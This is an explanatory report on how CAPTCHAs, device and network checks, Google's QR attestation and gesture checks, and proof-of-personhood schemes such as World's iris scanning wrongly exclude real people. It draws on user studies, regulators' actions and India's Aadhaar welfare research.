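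In the most recent test with visually impaired people, success depended heavily on the type of puzzle. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight audio CAPTCHAs on 36 visually impaired and 27 sighted people. On the first attempt, participants solved 23% of Google's puzzles, 80% of MTCaptcha's and all of Geetest's. The study used 240 puzzles, about 30 of each type if it divided them equally, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Google and Geetest is far too large to be chance.

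Surveys suggest that blind people still consider CAPTCHAs a serious problem. The accessibility organisation WebAIM received 1,539 responses to its tenth survey of screen reader users, in the winter of 2023–24. CAPTCHAs ranked first among the most problematic items on web pages, according to a summary by the University of Rochester. The latest survey, WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), has no results on CAPTCHAs, so it doesn't show whether the problem has eased. WebAIM warns that its respondents may not represent all screen reader users.

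None of these studies measured how deafblind people fare. In principle they can read text on a braille display, but someone who can neither see nor hear can't use a distorted picture or a sound recording. In the 2026 survey of screen reader users, 115 of the 1,780 respondents (6.5%) said they were blind and also deaf or hard of hearing, though some of them may hear well enough for an audio puzzle. Even research on accessible puzzles can miss deafblind people. All but one of Fanelle and colleagues' participants used a screen reader, but none used a braille display.

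### Language, dyslexia and age

Bursztein and colleagues collected more than 318,000 answers to 21 kinds of CAPTCHA from Mechanical Turk workers and a commercial solving service. Three people given the same puzzle all agreed on the answer 71% of the time for image puzzles, but only 31% of the time for audio ones. Non-native speakers of English were slower on image puzzles and very slightly less accurate.

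The gap widened when puzzles used English words. In one website's audio puzzle, a voice said a word and then spelled it out. Native speakers took 12 seconds and solved 73%, while other participants took 18 seconds and solved 65%. Most participants had a university degree, so the gap could be larger among people with less schooling in English.

CAPTCHAs in a local script can help. *A Usable and Secure Bengali CAPTCHA* (2026) tested several designs in Bengali script, and people solved the best one 90% of the time. But these puzzles shut out visitors who can't read the script, and who may not have the keys to type it. Research on audio CAPTCHAs still often leaves out people whose first language isn't English. *When Being Wrong Is Right* (2026), which compares 11 audio CAPTCHAs, recruited only native English speakers.

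There is less evidence on dyslexia. W3C argues that reading distorted letters requires the skill dyslexic people find hardest. It cites research in which people with learning disabilities solved such puzzles less reliably, but gives no success rate, and none of the large user studies reported results for dyslexic participants. W3C also points out that people with an anxiety disorder may struggle with a system in which users are expected to fail a few times.

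Older people take longer to solve CAPTCHAs, though the measured effect is small. In the Mechanical Turk study, solving time across all CAPTCHA types rose by about 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would need 4 or 5 seconds more than a 20-year-old. Bursztein and colleagues found a smaller slowdown and slightly higher accuracy with age. But only 58 of the 1,400 people in the Mechanical Turk study were 60 or older, and all of them were comfortable enough with computers to do paid work online. Neither result shows how an 85-year-old with failing eyesight would do.

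### Why the usual remedies fall short

Websites can make most images accessible to screen reader users by attaching a short description for the software to read aloud. But if a CAPTCHA's description contained the answer, a bot could read it too. W3C's accessibility guidelines therefore allow the description to say only that the image is a CAPTCHA, but require the site to also offer a version that uses a different sense.

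Audio CAPTCHAs help some blind people but not those who are also deaf, and they are little use to anyone in a noisy room. Software can transcribe clear speech, so designers add noise, which makes the puzzle harder for people too. Bigham told Marketplace that the audio puzzles people found easier were probably also the easiest for computers.

Fanelle and colleagues faced this trade-off in their own designs. Google's speech recognition correctly transcribed six of the nine puzzles with added pauses, but none of the three standard ones. Counting puzzles were harder to transcribe, but a bot guessing a number from 0 to 10 at random would be right about 9% of the time. Blind participants were most accurate on the sums, but W3C warns that arithmetic puzzles exclude people with dyscalculia, a learning disability that affects work with numbers.

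Some sites that offer an audio CAPTCHA don't always let visitors use it. According to W3C's 2021 draft, Google sometimes refused to play the audio because the visitor's computer or network "may be sending automated queries". This locked blind visitors out, at least temporarily, because they couldn't try the images as sighted visitors could. W3C says that CAPTCHAs without a usable alternative "fail to properly recognize users with disabilities as human".

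Disabled people could in theory register once and skip the puzzles, but W3C reports that they and their organisations usually oppose this because it exposes their disability and may stigmatise them. W3C prefers methods that require nothing from the visitor, and the New Zealand Government likewise advises public bodies to avoid CAPTCHAs where possible. A site can instead filter spam after people post it, limit what new accounts may do, or add a hidden form field that only bots fill in. The hotel company Hilton labels its hidden field as meant for robots, so that people whose screen readers find it know to leave it blank. These methods can also make mistakes. For example, a spam filter may delete a real person's comment.

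### The operators' case

Website operators have to deal with bots that buy up tickets, post spam and create fake accounts in bulk, and they pay staff to clean up the damage. They can also argue that a CAPTCHA bothers few visitors. Google introduced reCAPTCHA v3 with the promise that sites would no longer need to interrupt users with challenges, and at Irvine, four out of five sessions involved no puzzle.

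Another argument is that a puzzle can be useful without stopping every bot, because it makes each attempt more expensive. In 2010, a solving service charged Bursztein and colleagues half a cent per puzzle. At that price, a spammer who wants a million accounts must pay at least $5,000, which may be more than the accounts are worth. But half a cent would hardly deter a ticket tout who makes $50 on each resale. Prices may have changed a great deal since 2010, and software now solves many of these puzzles.

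Searles, Prapty and Tsudik reject the operators' case, concluding that reCAPTCHA v2 provides no real security and that websites should stop using it. Their evidence is published attacks that beat the system. These show that a determined attacker can get through, but not how many casual attackers give up.

Much of the favourable evidence comes from the companies themselves, including Google's promise about v3. The Irvine researchers measured solving times independently, but they took the 80% without a puzzle and the 19 failures from Google's dashboard. eBay's records for one week in 2009 show that users answered 98.5% of 14 million CAPTCHAs correctly, while Bursztein and colleagues estimated 93% for eBay's image puzzles. The difference may be partly because eBay's users could ask for a new puzzle if the first looked too hard. The records also don't show how many people left without answering.

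Companies' figures can also make CAPTCHAs look worse. Cloudflare has said that people take 32 seconds on average to complete one, about three times as long as Irvine's students took on image puzzles. Cloudflare gave that figure while proposing its own replacement for CAPTCHAs.

None of these studies compared abuse on the same website with and without a CAPTCHA. An operator could do this by switching the CAPTCHA off for a random share of visitors and counting the spam and completed sign-ups in each group. The difference in sign-ups by real people would also give the first good estimate of how many give up when they face a CAPTCHA.

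## What changes when websites check devices and accounts instead?

Checks on devices, networks and accounts spare most visitors a puzzle, but trying again rarely helps a person who fails one, who may need a different phone, internet provider or account history. In the clearest measurement of the harm, websites limited traffic from internet addresses shared by strangers three times as often as traffic from other addresses, although the shared traffic looked no more automated. Google's new phone-based check requires approved software, but Google says visitors who can't complete it may solve a puzzle instead.

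### Scoring equipment and history

Unlike a puzzle, a background score rests on evidence that visitors give off without trying. Google lists user behaviour, device information, IP addresses and past interactions among the signals that reCAPTCHA analyses. (An IP address is the number that tells a website where to send its pages.)

Site owners can also write rules about equipment directly. According to Google's *Fraud Defense release notes*, a feature released as a preview in July 2026 lets a site challenge visitors with a certain IP address, network or type of browser. A site could therefore challenge every customer of one internet provider.

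The release notes also show how hard it is to set a threshold. With a May 2026 update to the scoring software for iPhone apps, Google advised app owners to adjust their threshold "if you experience a high number of false positives". But an owner sees only scores and cannot tell which low-scoring visitors were people. Some of those turned away may complain, if they can find a way to. An owner could learn more by letting a random sample of low-scoring visitors through and checking later how many were real customers.

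### People who share an address

Many websites limit how many requests they accept from one IP address, assuming it belongs to one household or office. IPv4, the older address system, allows only 4.3 billion addresses, so many internet providers have hundreds or thousands of customers share each one. Customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it. If a site accepts 100 requests a minute from an address and each active visitor makes two, 51 active visitors would exceed the limit.

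Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, trained a classifier to recognise IP addresses that providers share among customers, then compared these with other addresses on the network of Cloudflare, whose bot scores many websites use. Cloudflare's scores labelled a median of 4.8% of requests from the shared addresses as automated, against 4.7% for the rest. The average was higher for the unshared addresses, at 13.1% against 7%, because some of them carried only bot traffic. Even so, Cloudflare's customers rate-limited the shared addresses three times as often, temporarily refusing or slowing further requests.

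This figure counts addresses instead of people, so it is not a false positive rate. Some of the limits may have stopped real abuse by one person, but they would also have affected everyone else behind the same address. The figures on automated traffic come from Cloudflare's own scores, which the comparison did not test against visitors known to be human.

The burden varies by region. Organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, so providers in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia rely more on shared addresses. African providers also assign more customers to each address.

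Sharing is becoming more common. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, studied the logs of a company whose servers deliver pages for many websites. One household's traffic jumps about from hour to hour, but the combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly each day. The researchers called an address "massively shared" if it met two conditions:

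- A 24-hour cycle was the strongest pattern in its traffic.
- The three strongest cycles together explained more than 70% of the variation in hourly requests (R² > 0.7).

In a trial on one American provider, the combined traffic of 75 or more subscribers consistently passed the 70% mark. During the week the researchers studied in July 2025, under 2% of active IPv4 addresses were massively shared, but these sent more than 40% of the traffic.

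A website that knows which addresses are shared can set a higher limit for them. Hsu and colleagues mention a technical proposal from May 2026 that would let network operators report such addresses, but it is unclear how many operators will adopt it.

People who use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another company's servers, also share addresses, as do users of Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from. Giotsas and Fayed give no blocking rate for VPNs. *TorPolice* (2017) cites a 2016 study of how websites treat anonymous users differently, but results that old would be a weak guide to the rules sites apply today. VPN users can switch the service off if they accept less privacy, while an internet provider's customers can't opt out of a shared address as easily.

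### Unusual browsers and assistive software

Some detectors look for contradictions in the information a browser sends, such as an iPhone label paired with a screen size that no iPhone has. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) tested a detector of this type and found a low but non-zero false positive rate among real users. It also identified situations where privacy tools could cause errors.

The paper recommends showing flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them, and storing the result in a cookie so they see fewer puzzles later. This would turn most errors into short delays. It would do less for visitors who delete their cookies or cannot solve the CAPTCHA.

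Assistive software can also make a person's input look odd. Someone who navigates by keyboard may never move the mouse, and dictation software may fill in a whole field at once. Google's *Accessibility* page states that reCAPTCHA works with major screen readers, but not how often its scoring mistakes screen reader users for bots. W3C reports that keyboard users often get more puzzles, which suggests that such mistakes happen, but gives no figure for how often.

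A site could measure this by asking people who use assistive software and people who don't to complete the same tasks. Since the site would know that everyone was human, any low score would be an error.

### How Google's QR code check works

In *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, Doctorow (2026) explains that users cannot alter what device attestation reports about their hardware and software. A protected part of the phone or computer, which the owner cannot modify, signs the report.

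Google's new check, reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification, applies this idea to phones. According to Google, it works as follows when a visitor is using a computer:

1. The website shows a QR code, a square pattern that a phone's camera can read.
2. The visitor scans the code with a phone.
3. The phone carries out the verification in its trusted execution environment, a protected area separate from ordinary apps.
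4. On Android, the visitor presses "Confirm verification" and then "Done". On an iPhone, "Done" is enough.

A visitor already browsing on a phone gets a button instead of a QR code. The table shows which phones meet the requirements listed on Google's support page.

| Visitor's phone | Can it complete the check? |
|---|---|
| Android, Google Play Services 25.41.30 or later | Yes |
| Android, older Play Services | After an update |
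| Android, no Play Services | No |
| iPhone, iOS 16.4 or later | Yes |
| iPhone, iOS 15.0 to 16.4 | With the reCAPTCHA app |
| iPhone, older than iOS 15.0 | No |
| No smartphone | No |

Google's developer guide lists iOS 16 as the minimum. Play Services is Google software that most Android phones run in the background. Some people install a version of Android without it, such as GrapheneOS, to limit what Google can collect about them.

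The check shows that someone or something operated an approved phone, but it does not directly test whether a person is present. It might therefore accept a fraudster with a room full of approved phones and reject a person with an old handset.

### Does it lock people out?

In May, Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) reported that phones without Play Services would fail the check by default, and that reCAPTCHA would show the QR code instead of the old image puzzles when it detected suspicious activity. But by late July, Google's support page called the check "an experimental challenge type in Preview" and said people who couldn't complete it could click a button for a visual or audio puzzle.

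If those buttons work as described, a GrapheneOS user can still get in after a delay. A blind visitor without an approved phone could fare worse, because the remaining option is one of Google's audio puzzles, which participants in the 2026 test mostly failed on the first try.

The puzzles also weaken the new check. Google introduced the QR code partly because sophisticated automation and click farms, where people solve puzzles for pay, can sometimes get past visual and audio challenges. A bot shown a QR code could click the same button as an honest visitor and get a puzzle it may be able to solve. If many bots do this, Google will have a reason to make the puzzles harder or remove them, and removing them would cause the lockout that the press described in May.

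People whose devices fail a security check can lose contactless payment if they have no fallback. Keverenge (2026), in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*, reports that Google's security checks keep GrapheneOS users out of Google Wallet. The GrapheneOS team says Google designed the checks to exclude competing systems, not to protect users. The team lists other ways to pay by phone in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America, but North America, home to about 35% of GrapheneOS users, has few.

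### EFF's objection and Google's reasons

EFF objects that attestation makes a device work for the website instead of its owner. A browser normally acts on its user's instructions, for example by blocking pop-ups. With attestation, the device reports facts that the user cannot change or withhold. A website could then refuse people who block ads or trackers, or who use add-ons to reformat pages because of epilepsy or poor eyesight. EFF calls the new check "every bit as bad" as Web Environment Integrity, a 2023 proposal to add attestation to web browsers, which Google dropped after a public outcry.

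The point about ad blockers and add-ons fits the 2023 proposal better than the QR check. Google says the verification happens on the phone, so it should not depend on which add-ons run in a computer's browser. EFF's concern about the choice of operating system applies fully to the QR check, because a person who removes Google's software from their phone fails for that reason alone.

Google argues that websites need stronger checks because AI agents can now carry out complicated transactions. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, says threats are moving from simple bots to hijacked agents and large-scale fraud with AI-made identities. The QR code is supposed to make automated fraud too expensive to be worthwhile. This is plausible because a fraudster can copy software for almost nothing but has to obtain phones.

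Zhen also says that Fraud Defense cut account takeovers by 51% on average by accurately distinguishing legitimate customers from abusers. The announcement doesn't include how many legitimate customers the system stopped. Without that figure, readers can't judge the system's accuracy, because a system could also reduce takeovers by turning away more people of every kind.

Since most Android phones have Play Services, the check probably excludes only a small share of visitors. But an unapproved phone fails the check every time, on every site that uses it, whereas a sighted person who misreads a puzzle can usually pass the next one.

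### The hand-gesture check

Google has also been testing a liveness check that uses the visitor's hand. The visitor gives the website access to a camera and makes a gesture such as a wave. Software then finds 21 points on the knuckles in the video and determines whether the hand belongs to a living person. Biometric Update had reported on the check by June 2026, and *Google wants you to prove you're human* (McNeal, 2026) described it in early July.

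Some people can't make the gestures because of paralysis, a tremor or a missing hand, and others have no camera. Google's *Hand gesture verification* says that reCAPTCHA continues to offer visual and audio puzzles to people who can't use gestures. This fallback helps someone who can't move their hands only if they have another way to operate the puzzle. Google's page gives no error rate for the gestures, so readers can't tell how often the software rejects people because of unusual hands or poor lighting.

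People who pass also give up some privacy. Google says it deletes the videos after the check and never links them to a person's identity. McNeal finds this less clear than it sounds, because Google also says on the same page that it stores the information it collects under its general privacy policy.

The check was easy to fool, at least in its early form. According to McNeal, testers passed by feeding a stock image of a person waving into software that imitates a webcam. That version could turn away people who cannot wave and still admit software showing a picture of someone waving.

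### An account that Google attributed to a bot

Wrongly flagging an account can do more harm than wrongly blocking a single visit. In late November 2026, Google disabled an account belonging to the programmer Noah Dunnagan. TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* reports that Google claimed a bot had created the account or used it alongside several others. Dunnagan had created it himself a few years earlier.

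*A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) adds that Google banned Dunnagan while he was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, its AI coding app. Millions of people saw his post about the ban. Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part". The company said its automated systems look for signs of hijacking or abuse and in rare cases produce false positives. It denied that the ban had anything to do with his use of AI.

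This was a secondary account, so the damage was limited. A person who loses a main Google account can lose their email, their photos and the means to reset passwords on other sites. TechSpot notes that an account may become eligible for deletion after a year. Dunnagan's post went viral and someone at Google DeepMind promised to help, but Sharma points out that most people in this position have only an appeal form.

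Errors that are "rare" can still affect many people at Google's size. If the company wrongly disabled one account in 100,000 each year, it would lock out 10,000 people for every billion accounts. Google did not say how rare the errors are. A count of successful appeals would give only a minimum for the number of errors, because some people give up or never hear back.

Google says it is expanding verification by text message so that more people can unlock their own accounts. This should shorten many lockouts, but it won't help someone who no longer has the phone number on record. A mistake also harms the person much less if the site asks for verification before banning the account, though this gives a real bot more time to do harm. Reddit's 2026 policy requires accounts that look automated to verify that a human runs them, whereas Dunnagan had to contest a ban that was already in force.

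### When a person sends an AI agent

Some website visitors are AI agents acting for a person, for example to compare prices or book a train. According to heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles*, Google's platform is now meant to detect these agents as well as distinguish people from bots. A dashboard added in July 2026 separates "verified" agents from "suspected" ones. Site owners can allow or block an agent based on its identity, its risk score and the type of automation. A shop could, for instance, let an agent browse but require a person at the checkout.

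If a railway's website blocks an AI agent that a customer sent to buy a ticket, it has correctly treated a machine as a machine, and the customer can still visit the site and buy the ticket. Whether the railway should accept agents is a question about its rules, and making the detector more accurate would not settle it. The railway would mistake a person for a machine if it closed the customer's account because it concluded that a bot owned it, or if it blocked a customer who was browsing unaided because their browser resembled an agent's.

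The distinction matters less to someone who can't use the site without help. A blind customer might send an agent to complete a form that a screen reader can't read. Screen readers are also software that helps people use a page, and a website that blocked them would shut out their users. Blocking the agent can shut out the customer too, even though the website classified the agent correctly.

Websites still have reason to be careful. An agent working for one customer may look just like one of a thousand that a ticket tout controls, and an attacker may take over an honest customer's agent. When an agent's behaviour looks suspicious, Google has the customer scan a QR code to show that a human is present before the agent continues. But a customer with an unapproved phone can't do this. Unless the site also accepts a puzzle that the customer can solve, it will treat the agent as if no real person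 were behind it.

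## Whom do proof-of-personhood schemes fail to recognise?

Many of the people these schemes fail to recognise probably never get scanned, because they live too far from a scanner or lack an accepted document. About 850 million people have no official identification. World, a scheme that scans irises, should very rarely mistake a newcomer for someone already enrolled, but that conclusion relies on an error rate World calculated itself. The best evidence of the harm such failures cause comes from Indian welfare programmes, where stricter identity checks cut off 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries at some point.

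### How the schemes work

World, formerly Worldcoin, is a project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It issues a digital credential called World ID. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* and WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of part of World's white paper, describe how a person gets one:

1. The person installs World's app on a smartphone and visits an Orb, a sphere fitted with cameras.
2. The Orb photographs the face and both irises and checks that a living person is present.
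3. Software isolates the iris from the eyelids and lashes and turns its texture into an iris code, a string of more than 10,000 zeros and ones.
4. World's computers compare the code with those of everyone already enrolled. Codes from two different eyes typically differ in about 45% of their digits, and two scans of the same eye in less than 30%.
5. If nothing matches, the person receives a World ID and the new code joins the database.

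World splits the comparison among several computers that work on encrypted data. Together they can make 50 million comparisons a second, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*.

In April 2026, World said it had scanned 18 million people and that their credentials had been used 150 million times, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication but some aren't buying it*. Its partners include Tinder and Zoom. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that in October World began selling the Zoom version to employers and announced tools for banks, though nobody had yet named a bank as a customer.

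Other issuers can rely on government documents. For example, an applicant shows a passport, and the issuer records that someone has used that passport number but not which credential it gave out. Many passports contain a chip with signed data, which is much harder to fake than a photograph of a driving licence. Adler and colleagues cite British Columbia's Person Credential as an example of an existing digital credential.

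Vouching schemes such as BrightID and Proof of Humanity rely on other users to confirm that someone is a person. They start with a small group verified in some other way, and a newcomer gets in once enough trusted members vouch for them. This can establish that a person exists, but someone with two separate circles of friends might collect two credentials. In a related project, Idena, participants take a kind of Turing test, according to *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation* (2025).

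The personhood credentials that Adler and colleagues propose could build on any of these methods. The proposal mainly adds a way to use a credential privately. The issuer lists a public key for each holder, who keeps the matching secret key. To enter a website, the holder produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that their secret key matches a key on the list without revealing which one. The holder's device also computes a pseudonym from the credential and the website's identity. This pseudonym is the same on every visit, so one person cannot open unlimited accounts on the site.

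### Getting as far as a scan

World's app was available in more than 150 countries by October 2026, but people still had to visit an Orb for "Proof of Human", according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). The gaming company Razer had asked customers to verify with World ID, and a user in Washington State complained on its forum, in *Issue with World as a human verification process*, that the nearest Orb was 643.5 miles away. Another user wrote in *World Id not available in usa* (2025) that the only identity document accepted as an alternative was a passport, which he had never needed. Two complaints don't show how common the problem is, and World may have added Orbs since. World now also offers to put Orbs in clients' offices, which helps people who work for those clients.

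Regulators have stopped World from enrolling people in some places. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in 2024, after finding that it collected face and iris images excessively, and the Philippines issued a cease-and-desist order in 2025. These orders protect residents' privacy, but a resident who needs a World ID for a foreign service may have to travel abroad to get one.

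Document-based schemes fail the 850 million people without official identification, who include many refugees. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a study of online age checks, lists migrants, homeless people and international visitors among those who may lack the required national document. It also lists older people among those who may struggle with the technology. A person can also lose eligibility by moving country or changing citizenship. Schemes based on vouching need no document, but they are hard to join for someone who knows nobody in them.

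Some people reach an Orb and still cannot enrol. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) notes that not everyone has an iris. World's software also rejects images that are blurred or show too little of the iris, and it checks for a wide-open eye looking into the camera. This could exclude a person with a drooping eyelid or involuntary eye movements. Error rates for iris matching omit these people because the software can only compare images good enough to produce a code. Measuring how many people are excluded would require counting everyone who tried to enrol.

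### Liveness checks in independent tests

A liveness check makes a false positive when it rejects a living person as a picture, mask or video. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested commercial checks on volunteers at a facility in Maryland, with a limit of 3% for this error. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that a check from the company ID R&D caught every fake and stayed within the limit on both Android phones in the test. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* concludes that the field's overall rejection rate for real people "needs improvement".

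The second company, Idemia, says its product caught every fake in each gender, race and skin-tone group and satisfied its users. DHS published its results without naming vendors, so the public knows mainly about companies that identified themselves, and a company with poor results has no reason to do that. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* says most of the other products had weaknesses that could affect security or accessibility.

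After the liveness check, many services compare the selfie with the photograph on an identity document, a step DHS has also tested. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that the better systems performed consistently across demographic groups and types of phone, but that many systems had trouble reading the face on the document, especially if the image was rotated. A newer round had 1,632 volunteers (Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*). Ten of its 16 systems met all the minimum standards, and five met the stricter goals (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*).

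A separate study of five commercial identity checks, summarised by Digital Government Hub, found larger differences between groups. Two products treated all groups equally within the margin of error, while one of the others rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often. One of the two equitable products still failed to recognise about one genuine user in ten (a false negative rate of 10.5%, give or take 4.5 points).

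New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs reports much better results for its own Identity Check service. In its *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report*, the software accepted every live submission from 148 volunteers. With a sample of that size, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 2%, and for a group with only 20 volunteers it could be as high as 14%. The test rules out a very large problem overall but could easily miss one that affects a small minority.

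All of these tests used selfies, mostly taken on ordinary phones. Their results apply well to document-based schemes and to the selfie check that World runs after enrolment, but less well to the Orb, which has its own cameras and takes infrared pictures.

### When a newcomer looks like someone already enrolled

A scheme that allows one credential per person has to compare each newcomer with everyone who came before. If each comparison has a probability f of a false match, and N people have enrolled, the probability that a new, honest applicant gets through all N comparisons is (1 − f)ᴺ. The probability of a wrongful rejection is therefore

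1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

Once 100 million people are enrolled, a new applicant has about a 9.5% chance of being wrongly rejected if the false-match rate is one in a billion per comparison, and a 0.01% chance if it is one in a trillion. Earlier applicants are compared with fewer people, so the average chance across the first 100 million applicants is about half as high. About 4.8 million of them would be wrongly rejected at the higher rate, and about 5,000 at the lower.

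An error rate that sounds tiny can thus make a large scheme unworkable. World's white paper compares several error rates for matching a single eye, and the table shows the formula's results for each with 100 million people enrolled. The last column assumes that the scheme rejects a newcomer only if both eyes match the same person, and that errors in the two eyes are independent, so the rate for a pair is the square of the rate for one eye.

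| System | Who produced the rate | False matches, one eye | Newcomers rejected, one eye | Newcomers rejected, both eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World's early planning estimate | World | 1 in 1 million | Almost all | 0.01% |
| World's model of its iris codes | World | 1 in 6 million | Almost all | 0.0003% |
| John Daugman's system | Daugman, who invented iris codes | 1 in 9 million | Almost all | 0.0001% |
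| NEC's algorithm | NIST, the US standards institute | 1 in 100 million | 63% | 0.000001% |

World concluded from calculations like these that it had to require a match on both eyes before rejecting someone. According to the white paper, the scheme would break down after a few million users if a match on either eye were enough.

World also publishes a false match rate of 1 in 40 trillion. This is almost exactly the square of the rate in its model for one eye, so it probably comes from the same assumption that errors in the two eyes' scans are independent. At that rate, a scheme with a billion members would wrongly reject about one newcomer in 40,000.

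The assumption that the two eyes' errors are independent matters a great deal. Two people's irises may have unrelated patterns, but a camera fault or an eye disease could spoil both of a person's codes at once. If one eye falsely matches at Daugman's rate, and the other eye also matches in 1% of those cases, the combined rate is about one in 900 million. A scheme with 100 million members would then wrongly reject 10% of newcomers instead of 0.0001%.

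World's own test cannot rule this out. It compared 2.5 million pairs of images and classified every pair correctly, but the images came from only 303 people, who form 45,753 different pairs. If each pair of people counts as one case, a test without errors shows only that the false match rate is below about 1 in 15,000. World acknowledges that it needs larger and more diverse data. It has also run its software on public image collections. *IRIS PERFORMANCE CARD* reports that the software did at least as well as the commercial programs in a 2005 contest, but that is little evidence of how it would perform on a database of millions.

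A border-control programme in the Middle East, which used Daugman's algorithms rather than World's, provides stronger evidence that iris matching can work at this scale. *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (2005) compared 632,500 images from people of 152 nationalities and found a false match rate below 1 in 200 billion at reasonable thresholds. At 1 in 200 billion, a scheme with 100 million members that checked only one eye would wrongly reject 0.05% of newcomers.

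A stricter threshold for declaring a match also lets more people enrol twice. In *BioBind*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested this with face images, and volunteers who deliberately changed their appearance got past the duplicate check in 1.8% of attempts. An operator can try to stop them by loosening the definition of a match, but more honest newcomers will then fail the check.

An honest person whom the scheme rejects as a duplicate would also struggle to prove that they had never enrolled, because not enrolling leaves no record. World's privacy design may make this harder. The signed images from the Orb stay on each user's phone, so World's staff may have no pictures to compare.

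### Failed checks after enrolment, and lost credentials

A person who has enrolled must often prove later that the credential is still theirs, because people could otherwise sell or steal credentials. This check compares the holder with one stored record, so its error rate does not grow with the size of the database. An honest person fails it if the software misses a real match, whereas at enrolment they fail if the software wrongly reports a match with someone else's record.

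In a 2018 NIST test of iris recognition, the best program failed to recognise the right person about once in 175 comparisons when set to accept the wrong person once in 100,000. World uses faces instead of irises to check that someone is the right person. On Zoom, it compares the photograph taken by the Orb, a new selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the person's picture for 24 hours by default, or for up to 30 days if the employer chooses.

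Small error rates add up over many checks. If an employee renews the badge on 250 working days a year and each check has a 1% chance of wrongly failing, the employee has a 92% chance of at least one failure that year. A second selfie would usually fix this within a minute, but it may not help someone whose face has changed since the Orb photographed it, for example because of surgery. A colleague on the call will see only that the badge is missing.

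Losing the credential is harder to fix, because protecting members' privacy makes recovery more difficult. An issuer that keeps no information about its members cannot tell which credential belonged to the person asking for a new one. If it replaces credentials on request, people can collect several. Adler and colleagues suggest back-up codes, security questions or hardware tokens, all of which a person can also lose or forget.

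Another suggestion is to give credentials short expiry dates, so that a person who loses one need only wait for the next renewal. The average wait would be six months with yearly renewal and about two weeks with monthly renewal. But if renewal required a visit to the enrolment site, a monthly trip would be impossible for a user who lives 643.5 miles from an Orb.

A software change can also require some people to visit an Orb again. World expects to improve its iris codes over time and may eventually have to recompute the old ones from the original images. Members who have kept their images can do this on their phones or through a temporary upload, but others would have to return to an Orb.

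### What failed identity checks cost poor people in India

Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system, puts people through steps similar to those in personhood checks, and economists have measured what happened to people who failed. Its errors differ from false positives in bot detection because it checks who someone is, not whether they are human.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) uses randomised and natural experiments to study stricter biometric rules in India's largest welfare programme, which supplies subsidised food. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

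The biometric check itself seems to have achieved little. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a reply on Ideas for India by three economists to critics of their study, reports that in the state of Jharkhand the check neither reduced the diversion of food nor improved the service. It increased exclusion by 2.4%, mainly among households that had not yet linked their ration cards to an Aadhaar number. People also made more wasted trips to collect their rations, presumably because the check had failed. The critics, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors, agree about what the check itself did. They had objected, on the same site, that summaries of the study gave the impression that the check had reduced diversion.

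Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards between 2016 and 2018 to remove "ghost" beneficiaries, people who supposedly did not exist. The Wire reported that, in a sample survey, close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. There may have been few ghost beneficiaries, and with such a low base rate even a fairly careful procedure could produce this result, as with AI detectors.

Mistakes were serious because the same check controlled access to food. A missing badge on a dating app matters far less. But Adler and colleagues suggest that governments and aid organisations might use personhood credentials to screen out fraudulent AI-written applications, and they acknowledge that extra steps tend to keep eligible people from claiming benefits. The Indian results would be a direct warning for such a programme. After more than a decade of research, Muralidharan and colleagues advise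 governments that use biometric checks to build in safeguards against exclusion, including a fallback that works offline.

### The proposers' answers and the critics' replies

Personhood credentials could correct some of the mistakes that other checks make. Adler and colleagues imagine Bob, who lost fluent speech after a medical incident and now makes phone calls with an AI version of his own voice. Companies that filter out AI-voiced scammers hang up on him. With a credential, he could show that he is a real person without having to explain his illness. The paper also notes that about 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity for online transactions, and some of them might find a personhood credential easier to get. (Several of its authors worked at OpenAI or Microsoft, which sell the kind of AI that makes such credentials useful.)

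To limit exclusion, the paper recommends several issuers that use different methods. Someone without a passport could scan an iris, and someone without an iris could ask friends to vouch for them. Two issuers that each failed 5% of people independently would together exclude only 0.25%, but the failures are likely to overlap. A refugee may lack documents, live far from a scanner and know few people in the country. Each website also decides which issuers to accept, so a credential from the second issuer is useless on a site that accepts only the first. And every additional issuer lets a fraudster get one more credential. Adler and colleagues accept this in exchange for more choice, as long as the total per person stays small.

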